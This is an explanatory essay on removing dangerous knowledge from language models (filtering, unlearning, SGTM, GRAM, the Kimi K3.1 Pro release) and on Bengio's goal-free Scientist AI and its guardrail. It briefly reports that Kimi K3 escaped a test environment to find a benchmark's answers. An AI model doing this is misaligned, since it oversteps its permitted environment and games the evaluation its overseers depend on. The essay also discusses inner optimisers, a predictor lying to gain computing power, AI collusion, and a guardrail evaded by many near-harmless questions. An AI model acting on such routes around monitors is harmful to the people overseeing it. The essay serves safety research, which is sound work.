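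Filtered models can still use missing facts when a text supplies them, and this weakness matters more for gaining resources than for weapons. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a text can read it without the model's help, which limits how much the model adds. This is reassuring about human misuse, but less so about an agent with a browser, which could look up the facts it lacks and act on them.

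Anthropic ran a similar experiment, with a milder result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how the company filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of the model's knowledge that remained was

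(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filter removed a third of the model's hazardous knowledge. The model did not get significantly worse at chemistry and biology, programming or prose, although the results in mathematics were noisy. But the unfiltered model knew little about the hazardous material, so there was not much to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test how quickly further training would bring the knowledge back.

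Chen and colleagues also found that choosing a good filter is difficult, because one that does well in tests may not work on real training data. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's larger models, was the best at sorting hazardous from harmless documents in a model-written test set. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the model-written ones.

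*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, proposes removing single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. This might preserve more of the science, since a virology paper could stay in the data without its few hazardous passages. Outsiders rarely learn which filters companies use. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. But in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

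### Unlearning

*Unlearning* changes a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. This costs far less than training a new model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of unlearning and a method for doing it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to the most dangerous knowledge but leave out that knowledge, so that publishing them would not help anybody build a weapon.

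The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), needs two collections of text. The *forget set* contains material like what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia. RMU then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of |M′(t) − c·u|² over the tokens t in the forget set

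L_retain = average of |M′(t) − M(t)|² over the tokens t in the retain set

M(t) is the original model's internal state at one layer for token t, and M′(t) is the changed model's. u is a fixed random direction, and c is a large number. The first term pushes the changed model's internal state on hazardous text towards a large value that later layers can't use. The second term penalises any change to the internal state on ordinary text, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

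| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing would again score 25%. Zephyr lost about 84% of its score above chance on hazardous biology and about 3% on general knowledge. The general knowledge score is an average over 57 subjects, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in virology and introductory computer security dropped steeply. Li and colleagues did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability. A developer who wanted a scientific model would have more reason to hesitate.

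The scores also look too low to be explained by ignorance alone. A model that knew no biology could still get 46% on the biology questions by picking the longest answer, but the models scored close to 30%. RMU probably disrupts how a model responds to such questions in general, including its ability to guess sensibly. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked an unlearned model to make it reveal an answer and it produced gibberish.

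This disruption can also affect ordinary work. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that one harmless word from the field a model was trained to forget can make it misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question. A medical researcher who mentioned a virus in passing might get nonsense back.

The knowledge may still be in the weights. RMU adjusts only three layers, and Li and colleagues suspected that it might hide knowledge more than erase it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, supports this suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working after they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. A developer could undo unlearning by accident while teaching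 a model some new chemistry.

Researchers still test new unlearning methods on old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) used Zephyr-7B, as Li and colleagues did in 2024. Results from such a small model may not carry over to one that can plan a research project.

*Distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one, may make unlearning last longer. If the old model has gone through unlearning, it behaves as though it lacked the knowledge, and the new network copies this behaviour without inheriting the weights in which traces of the knowledge remain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same outputs as a model that had never learned the material, but the trained models kept hidden abilities that further training could bring out. Distillation removed these abilities and kept the wanted behaviour. O'Brien and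 colleagues note that the models were small, the largest having 500 million weights, and that the attempts to restore the abilities stopped at 500 steps.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A third approach is to decide during training where in the network the knowledge will go. It began in 2024 with *gradient routing*, a method that controls which weights learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every layer for the knowledge they may want to remove. When the model reads a text labelled as biology, only the reserved part learns. When it reads a text labelled as something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Texts that the classifier was unsure about can change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights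 to zero.

Bad labels weaken this method less than they weaken filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. Spanish stories without a label still mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights were already the best in the network at Spanish. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from a few missed stories. The leak into other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

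In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than filtered models did. The same was true when they measured what it knew of neighbouring fields such as medicine and chemistry. The cost was 6% more computing for the same general performance. They then trained each model on biology until it was as good at predicting biology text as an ordinary model:

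| Method of removal | Biology text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

So removing knowledge during training lasted about seven times as long as removing it afterwards. The stricter filter removed three more sciences but added only 7 million tokens of resistance, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who wants to keep as much science as possible.

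Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several fields at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable group of neurons, or module, for each field. They trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run produces sixteen versions of the model.

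They measured each version by its *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 0.5 means the version predicts the text only as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training. Deleting a module lowered the ratio for its field nearly as much as filtering that field out of the data, and the ratio for general text hardly changed. Further training on the missing field restored little, but a model treated with the unlearning method MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

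Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 5 billion weights. After they removed virology, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the subject. However, these larger models were still better at virology than smaller models that had also had it removed, presumably because a model that is better at general biology can work out more virology for itself.

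The LessWrong post *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises a question that nobody has tested. Such models might re-derive any missing knowledge. The models in these experiments are far too weak to do research, so they could not have rediscovered much.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists other limits. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they could do something like break into a network. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some abilities might be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

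*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines that last problem directly by comparing six models trained with SGTM for between none and all of their training steps. The more of a model's training used SGTM, the less its internal representation of biology overlapped with that of other subjects. Unlearning did more damage to other subjects in the models with more overlap. A developer can therefore reduce the damage from later unlearning by preparing for it during training. However, the experiment covers only one field of knowledge, so it does not show whether the planning a model uses in the laboratory could be separated from the planning it uses in business.

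### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest known test of removing a way to gain resources is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training data. The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports the decision amid growing fears that more autonomous AI will speed up hacking.

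Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so this is much closer to a controlled experiment than most commercial releases. Moonshot tested both versions and K3 on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The share of the improvement that survived the cuts is

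(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

This figure slightly understates the effect of the cuts, because scores near 100% leave little room to differ. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. Measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends, the model kept about 73% of the gain. By either measure, it became far better at hacking while its developer was trying to hold that skill back. Constantin adds that DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count, so the cuts did put Kimi behind its competitor.

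The most likely reason is that training in ordinary programming supplied most of the skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. An agent that can read an unfamiliar program, try something, study the error and try again has much of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview seems to have gained its hacking skill the same way. If Moonshot's cuts were thorough, the dedicated material accounted for less than ten points of Kimi's 57-point gain.

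Another explanation would make the result less discouraging. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The cuts could therefore affect only what the model learned after K3's pretraining, and whatever K3 had read about security was still in the weights. K3 already knew a fair amount about security. NIST, the US standards agency, found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the open-weight model that had been best at security in June. Perhaps the later training mostly taught the new model to use knowledge it already had. If so, filtering the data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have cut the hacking score much further.

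Only a new pretraining run could show which explanation is right, and for a model of this size that would be very expensive. It is also uncertain how much programming skill the cuts removed. The released model still scores well on coding, but measuring the loss would require giving the same test to a version trained without the cuts. And since the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power could train the model on the missing material.

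### Facts and skills

Filtering worked much better on biological weapons than on hacking. The biology tests check whether a model knows facts, while Moonshot's test checks whether it can carry out a task, and that difference probably matters in any model. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including the size of the models.

A developer can list specific facts and filter them out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the data. They contrast it with propensities such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A model can learn to be rude without seeing any particular document, and when other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

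Skills such as bargaining and planning seem to fall between the two. A model can lack them, as it can lack a fact, but it doesn't learn them from a small set of documents. Bargaining appears in novels, emails, court records and advice columns, and planning appears in nearly everything people write.

| Target | Where a model learns it | Does science need it? | Prospects for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
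| Details of dangerous viruses | A small number of specialist papers | Only some virology | Good, if the developer filters before training |
| How a cloud company checks identity | Help pages and forums | No | Easy to filter, but an agent with a browser can look it up |
| Exploiting software flaws | Security reports and ordinary code | It needs the programming underneath | Partial, as with Kimi |
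| Bargaining | Stories, letters and conversations of every kind | Hardly | Unknown |
| Planning | Almost everywhere | Yes | Poor, because removing it would damage science |

Planning is hard to remove without harming scientific ability, because a model that could not plan could not design a series of experiments. Removing bargaining would take away almost nothing a model needs for science, but the text to remove is hard to find. Anthropic's trouble with classifiers for weapons material suggests that a classifier for bargaining would make many mistakes, so a method that tolerates poor labels, such as SGTM or GRAM, would have an advantage.

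Persuasive ability is also hard to separate from scientific ability. In the persuasion experiments, models changed people's minds most effectively by filling the conversation with facts and evidence. A developer can't remove the ability to do this from a scientific model without making it worse at explaining its results.

Good text on dangerous biology is hard to find, which helps keep models trained without it from regaining that knowledge. A model trained without business skills would not have this protection, because books on negotiating are easy to find. A model may even improve at negotiating without such text. Gemma, Google's small model, learned to bargain better by practising against other models.

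AlphaFold is the extreme case because it learned from no human writing. Nobody has measured how much human writing a general scientific model could do without.

### Testing the removal of a skill

None of these experiments tried to remove skill at bargaining, persuasion or acting as an agent. The closest proposals target how models behave. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do so, but they have not tried it. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on removing discussion of AI safety from training data to see how a model's behaviour changes. One idea behind this work is that models may misbehave partly because their training data describes AI systems misbehaving.

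Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to a model with its business skill removed. It lacked the business training that Opus 4.7 had, and it earned less in the vending simulation. But it still made a profit and, like Moonshot, Anthropic left out only late, specialised training.

A proper test would need a model large enough to bargain. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma would be large enough, since it bargained reasonably well before it had any practice. The researchers would build a classifier for text in which people haggle, sell or persuade each other, then pretrain one model without the text it flags. They would pretrain a second model with the same amount of text removed at random, to show how much ability is lost simply from training on less text.

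Both models would then get identical training in mathematics, code and the use of tools. This step is essential, because the Kimi and Mythos results suggest that general training can rebuild a skill that the developer left out. After it, the researchers would test both models on contract negotiations, a simulated shop and scientific problems, with prompts that push them to do their best. If A is a model's score at gaining resources and S its score in science, both in standard deviations, the result to look at is

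selectivity = (A_random − A_filtered) − (S_random − S_filtered)

A large positive number would mean that the filter hurt bargaining and trading much more than science. A number near zero could mean that both fell by similar amounts or that neither fell, so the researchers would have to report the two differences separately. They should also repeat the negotiations with a bargaining handbook in the prompt, since filtered biology models did well when the prompt included the facts.

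Yudkowsky's view implies that any gap in bargaining should mostly close during the training in mathematics and code, at least in a strong enough model. On Ngo's view it should last until somebody trains the model to bargain. If the gap did last, the next question would be how long it takes to undo:

relearning ratio = (practice deals the filtered model needs) / (practice deals the other model needs)

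where both models have to reach the same score. A ratio near 1 would mean that the filter gave no lasting protection. Even a ratio of 10 might not be enough for an open-weight model, because Gemma needed only about 7,200 practice negotiations to overtake much larger models, and a computer can run 72,000 without any human taking part.

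## Can a model predict and explain the world without pursuing goals in it?

Filtering and unlearning aim to make a model safer by limiting what it knows. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, instead proposes a system without goals. His design, Scientist AI, would learn whatever it can about the world, including how people get rich, but would have no preference about what happens next. That would change the system's propensities but not its abilities.

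Bengio and his team first described Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that AI companies risk losing control of the general-purpose agents they are building. Scientist AI would instead help human scientists, check the actions of other companies' agents, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics and lists the assumptions it requires.

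*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats a goal as a preference between outcomes. It compares two programs that sort items into classes. The first learns only to give accurate probabilities, so it counts as having no goal. The second has a preference because its developer counts mistakes about one class double. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Scientist AI should be like a good climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people do something stupid because of it.

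### One question, step by step

Suppose a chemist asks the system whether adding a mild oxidant will raise the yield of a failing reaction. The probabilities below are only illustrations.

Before training, a program rewrites the raw text, a step that LawZero, Bengio's organisation, calls *contextualization*. It turns almost every statement into a record of who said it and when. If a chemist wrote in 2015 that oxidants are useless in this reaction, the program records that the chemist claimed this in 2015, which is true even if the claim is false. The program records something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A website that calls the Earth flat therefore teaches the system only about the people who wrote it.

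The *Predictor* is a neural network that learns from these records. It takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

P₀ is the *prior*, the probability before seeing any data, which is higher for explanations with shorter descriptions. D_n is the set of n records. P_n is the *posterior*, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from that prior and those records. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so the network approximates it. For the chemist's question, y is "the yield rises", x describes the reaction and the additive, and the network's quick estimate might be 45%.

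A second trained component, the *Explainer*, can improve on the quick answer by proposing hidden causes. One might be z, "the catalyst stops working for lack of an oxidant". The Predictor estimates how likely z is, and how likely y is with and without it:

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z)

= 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

In practice, the system would average over several sets of such statements. It can show the chemist the statements that the 60% is based on.

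During training, whenever a record shows that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also include the claim itself among the possible hidden causes. To explain why the chemist in 2015 called oxidants useless, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that they are useless. Bengio and colleagues rely on this to teach the system about facts in fields such as history, where nearly every record is of what someone said.

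Before the answer goes out, the *guardrail* uses the same Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of a harm H, which people have specified in advance:

increase = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. A negative result counts as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Say that H is a mass poisoning and α is 0.1. Releasing the answer about the oxidant leaves the chance of H at about one in a million, so the chemist gets her answer. Instructions for making a nerve agent might raise it to three in a million, an increase of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and the system would withhold them.

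Only the Predictor has to be free of goals. The guardrail has the goal of avoiding harm, but it follows an explicit rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues even allow the component that proposes explanations to produce self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral Predictor evaluates them.

The first step, contextualization, is the least developed. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. This gap matters for the chemist's question because most measured yields reach a model through published papers, and some published yields are wrong. If the program records all of them as facts, errors and fraud enter the data as true, but if it records them all as claims, few chemical facts remain as a basis for everything else.

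### Training that ignores consequences

In *consequence-invariant training*, developers never select a model based on the effects of its deployed answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the weight updates, and the choice between saved versions of the model. The rule covers predicted and hoped-for effects as well as actual ones, and developers may not select even for good effects.

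| Training method | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the records in a fixed dataset | Yes | The score depends only on the records |
| Predicting what would follow from an action | Yes | The score depends on accuracy, not on whether the result is welcome |
| Learning from recordings of what other agents did | Yes | These are ordinary data about the past |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | No | It rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them |
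| Reinforcement learning in a shop or a browser | No | It rewards what the model brings about |
| Keeping the version whose forecasts did best after release | No | A version could do best by changing the world to fit its forecasts |
| Feeding the effects of a model's answers back into the same training run | No | Only a later run may use them, as past data |

The design forbids methods that developers now rely on to turn a base model into a useful agent, which is a large sacrifice. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning on mathematics problems should also be forbidden, since the reward depends on the answer itself and not on what anyone does with it. The design can do without this training, because a checked proof can be added to the data as a fact.

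Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts is risky if the reward depends on the future. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that a system trained to keep making good predictions could benefit from lying now, because the lie might get it more computing power for a better version of itself or make the world easier to predict. This is another example of instrumental convergence, even though the system's goal is only to be right. Such deception doesn't improve the Predictor's score when that score depends only on old records.

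Bengio and colleagues also define the property formally. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The training score J must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

where σQ is the Predictor with its answers relabelled to match. Suppose two firms are equally likely to win a contract, and σ swaps the futures in which the first wins with those in which the second wins. A Predictor whose answers tend to help the first firm must get the same score as its mirror image, whose answers help the second just as much. Training then has no reason to favour either.

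This swap does not prevent a Predictor from steering towards a future in which neither firm wins, because swapping the firms leaves that future unchanged. Bengio and colleagues give another example of the same limit. They add that it would be hard to certify from a system's answers alone that its training met the definition.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards consequences could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. In one of their examples, H is that the system causes a single actor, possibly the system itself, to accumulate money, computing power or political influence. To cause this, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many separate answers, so that the guardrail let them all through.

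They sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, each containing Predictors with about the same training error. The bound depends on two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random weights, as they do before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band.

The proof is short. With B standing for a band,

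P(dangerous) = Σ P(B) · P(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ P(B) · C_bad · R_shell = C_bad · R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Two invented cases show how much depends on C_bad. Suppose that at most one random network in a trillion is dangerous in any band. If training makes dangerous Predictors up to a thousand times as common within a band, then

C_bad · R_shell = 10³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹

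so the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training makes them up to a trillion times as common, then

C_bad · R_shell = 10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 1

and the bound is empty, since no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

Training can favour a rare kind of network by a factor of more than a trillion. Far fewer than one in a trillion random networks write good English, yet developers routinely produce networks that do. But training finds those networks by reducing error, and C_bad measures only concentration among Predictors with the same error. Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training contains no other signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence.

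To show how small R_shell might be, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause harm on a large scale, it would have to misjudge 100 risky moments with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, as they point out, and a neural network's mistakes are often far from independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone, for example, might make most of the 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. Its share could be closer to one in a hundred than to 10^−20,000.

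An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

P(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how far training happens to select dangerous Predictors, and K₀ measures how far the choice of starting weights does. N is the number of different patterns of mistakes that would cause the harm, and the last term measures how rare such patterns are. Because d, roughly the number of questions anyone could ask, is astronomically large, the bound is tiny unless Ψ is almost zero or another term is also enormous. Bengio and colleagues concede that the last term could collapse if the dangerous mistakes barely raise the training error. They therefore require training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should make such mistakes raise the error more.

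### Proofs and assumptions

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal Predictor, P_n, is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| If C_bad is finite, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved |
| If the Predictor approaches P_n, unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved |
| With enough computing, the Predictor does approach P_n | Assumed |
| The best explanations of what people say usually include facts about the world | Assumed, with an informal argument |
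| The Predictor understands factual questions even in fields with few recorded facts | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Informal argument only |
| Even P_n is safe enough behind the guardrail over the whole period of use | Assumed |
| Nobody chose the prior or the data in order to steer the answers | Assumed |

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so the assumption that P_n itself is safe enough needs particular care. With α at 0.1, the guardrail releases an answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects of a hundred such answers added up, the log-odds would rise by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,000. Someone planning a theft could ask a hundred questions that each look nearly harmless. The guardrail can take earlier questions into account, but the design does not require it to. Bengio and colleagues suggest a budget for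 total risk and leave the details to future work.

Their argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It leaves out people who misuse an honest Predictor, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that people build on top of it. The first omission is serious by Bengio's own account, since he told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than loss of control.

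Experiments could refute parts of the theory. If researchers found that dangerous Predictors were common among those with similar training error, R_shell could not be small. Finding none would prove much less, because a random network almost never has an error as low as a trained one's, and the low-error bands are the ones that matter in use. Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches P_n and becomes as safe as P_n. This result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that anyone could build.

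### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network that learns only to predict might still develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that searches for ways to reach some goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would still have to produce a long, coordinated series of wrong estimates of harm. They expect such a series to be rare, whatever causes it, and training penalises it.

That reply depends on C_bad being small, which is the point in dispute. To predict people, the Predictor has to represent how they plan and deceive. If reusing that machinery also made its other predictions more accurate, training could favour Predictors with inner optimisers, even without rewarding them for the consequences of their predictions.

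A commenter on the forum post that announced *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly worried that a model that represents deceptive agents might draw an analogy between them and itself. The commenter also thought that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. For example, a program that grades chess moves becomes a player once someone plays the moves it grades highest. If several models of the world fit the data equally well, a very intelligent system might be able to choose between them without anyone noticing.

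The reply on the forum was that danger comes in degrees. At one extreme, a competent system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded based on a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, a system whose score depends directly on its answers could still become an agent by accident, but it wasn't selected for being good at causing outcomes. The commenter agreed that the proposals make agency less likely, but expected them to fail in superhuman systems. The later papers address the choice between models of the world by using a posterior that averages over all of them. A real network only approximates that average, so some freedom in the choice remains.

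Another commenter suggested that if pursuing goals helps a system become more capable, a system without goals needs more computing power to reach the same level, which could make hidden goals more likely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues the opposite, that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. Settling this would require training both kinds of system and comparing them at the same level of ability.

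The Predictor might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*. An ordinary language model answers as some person would, even when its internal state contains better information. Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by separating questions about facts from questions about what people say, and by stating its hidden causes in plain language. But some of what a network learns may be impossible to put into words.

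Bengio and colleagues concede that they have solved only part of this problem, and argue that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to the same coordinated mistakes. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes the narrower claim that the system may leave out some of what it has learned but won't lie. That is good enough for a scientific assistant but less reassuring for a guardrail, which fails if its estimates leave out what the network has learned about a danger.

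### Predictions that change the world

Suppose somebody asks a model how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the published forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so a model that could choose between them would have power over the bank. Anyone who had bet against the bank would benefit from the 90% forecast.

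Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor to treat its own answer as an outside intervention, written do(answer = q). An answer is consistent if it remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

For the bank, this equation has two solutions, 0.05 and 0.9. The scaffold chooses between them using an explicit rule, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted harm. If the equation has no solution, the scaffold can choose the answer that comes closest to solving it.

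This is an improvement because it moves the choice from the network's weights to a rule that people can check. It works only if the Predictor accurately judges the effects of each possible answer, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Another idea, from the 2025 proposal, was to ask for the probability in an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence. The commenter who gave the chess example objected that this fails if AI systems collude.

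A plan can also influence the world. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* warns that if somebody asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail should withhold such a plan, but only if the Predictor recognises the danger and the people who specified H included it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding Scientist AI with partly independent checks, so that its estimate would not be the only safeguard against, for example, an agent's harmful software patch. That seems wise, because so much of the safety case still rests on assumptions.

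### Cost, timing and prototypes

The guarantees hold only if developers train the network from scratch. Bengio expects this to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because the raw text and the type of network can be the same. LawZero can't afford to train a system on the scale of the leading models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and that such a system would cost billions.

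A company that used Scientist AI as a guardrail for its own agent would have to train two models. Bengio thinks the guardrail could be smaller than the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. He also warns that an agent much smarter than its guardrail might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, which limits how much a company could save by shrinking the guardrail.

Bengio believes that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because its reasoning has to be consistent, like the steps of a proof. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, he would expect companies to be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The first reason is weaker now that the paper has come out, in July.

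Critics also fear that the system will arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that it will always lag behind AI that can explore, partly on the grounds that a system may be unable to learn causes without acting. To avoid arriving too late, Bengio plans to build rough versions early. LawZero intends to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, and to fine-tune existing models on contextualized data to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. A fine-tuned model is the version most likely to be ready in time, but Bengio accepts that the guarantees would not cover it.

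LawZero has not published results from a trained Scientist AI. In late November 2026, the papers on its research page included one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers masked or added noise to part of a model's internal state at one sentence, and the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it does not test the Scientist AI design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can say how good such a system would be at science.

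### What the Predictor would know about gaining resources

The design does not remove knowledge of how to gain resources. The Predictor would be trained on the same raw text as a language model, including sales manuals, court records and reports on software flaws. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization loses no information, and that one could in principle recover a language model's next-word predictions from a good enough Predictor. If so, the Predictor would contain roughly as much knowledge of bargaining and hacking as a base model trained on that text.

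That knowledge would be easy to use. Suppose a vending business sells cans for $2, and its owner asks how likely a supplier is to accept various offers. If the Predictor gives 20% for an offer of $1.00 a can and 90% for $1.20, the expected profits per can are

0.2 × ($2.00 − $1.00) = $0.20

0.9 × ($2.00 − $1.20) = $0.72

and the owner should offer $1.20. A few lines of code could make this choice thousands of times a day, with no goal anywhere in the Predictor. The 2025 proposal itself warned that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking what to do next and feeding back the results. Bengio now intends to build a guarded agent on the same principle.

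The Predictor might be a clumsy adviser at first, because it would lack the practice that reinforcement learning gives. Wiblin pointed out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from recordings of what agents did and what happened next. Recordings like these helped Yandex's model on agent tests. Such recordings would make Scientist AI more useful, but any that showed agents opening accounts or renting servers would also teach it how to do those things.

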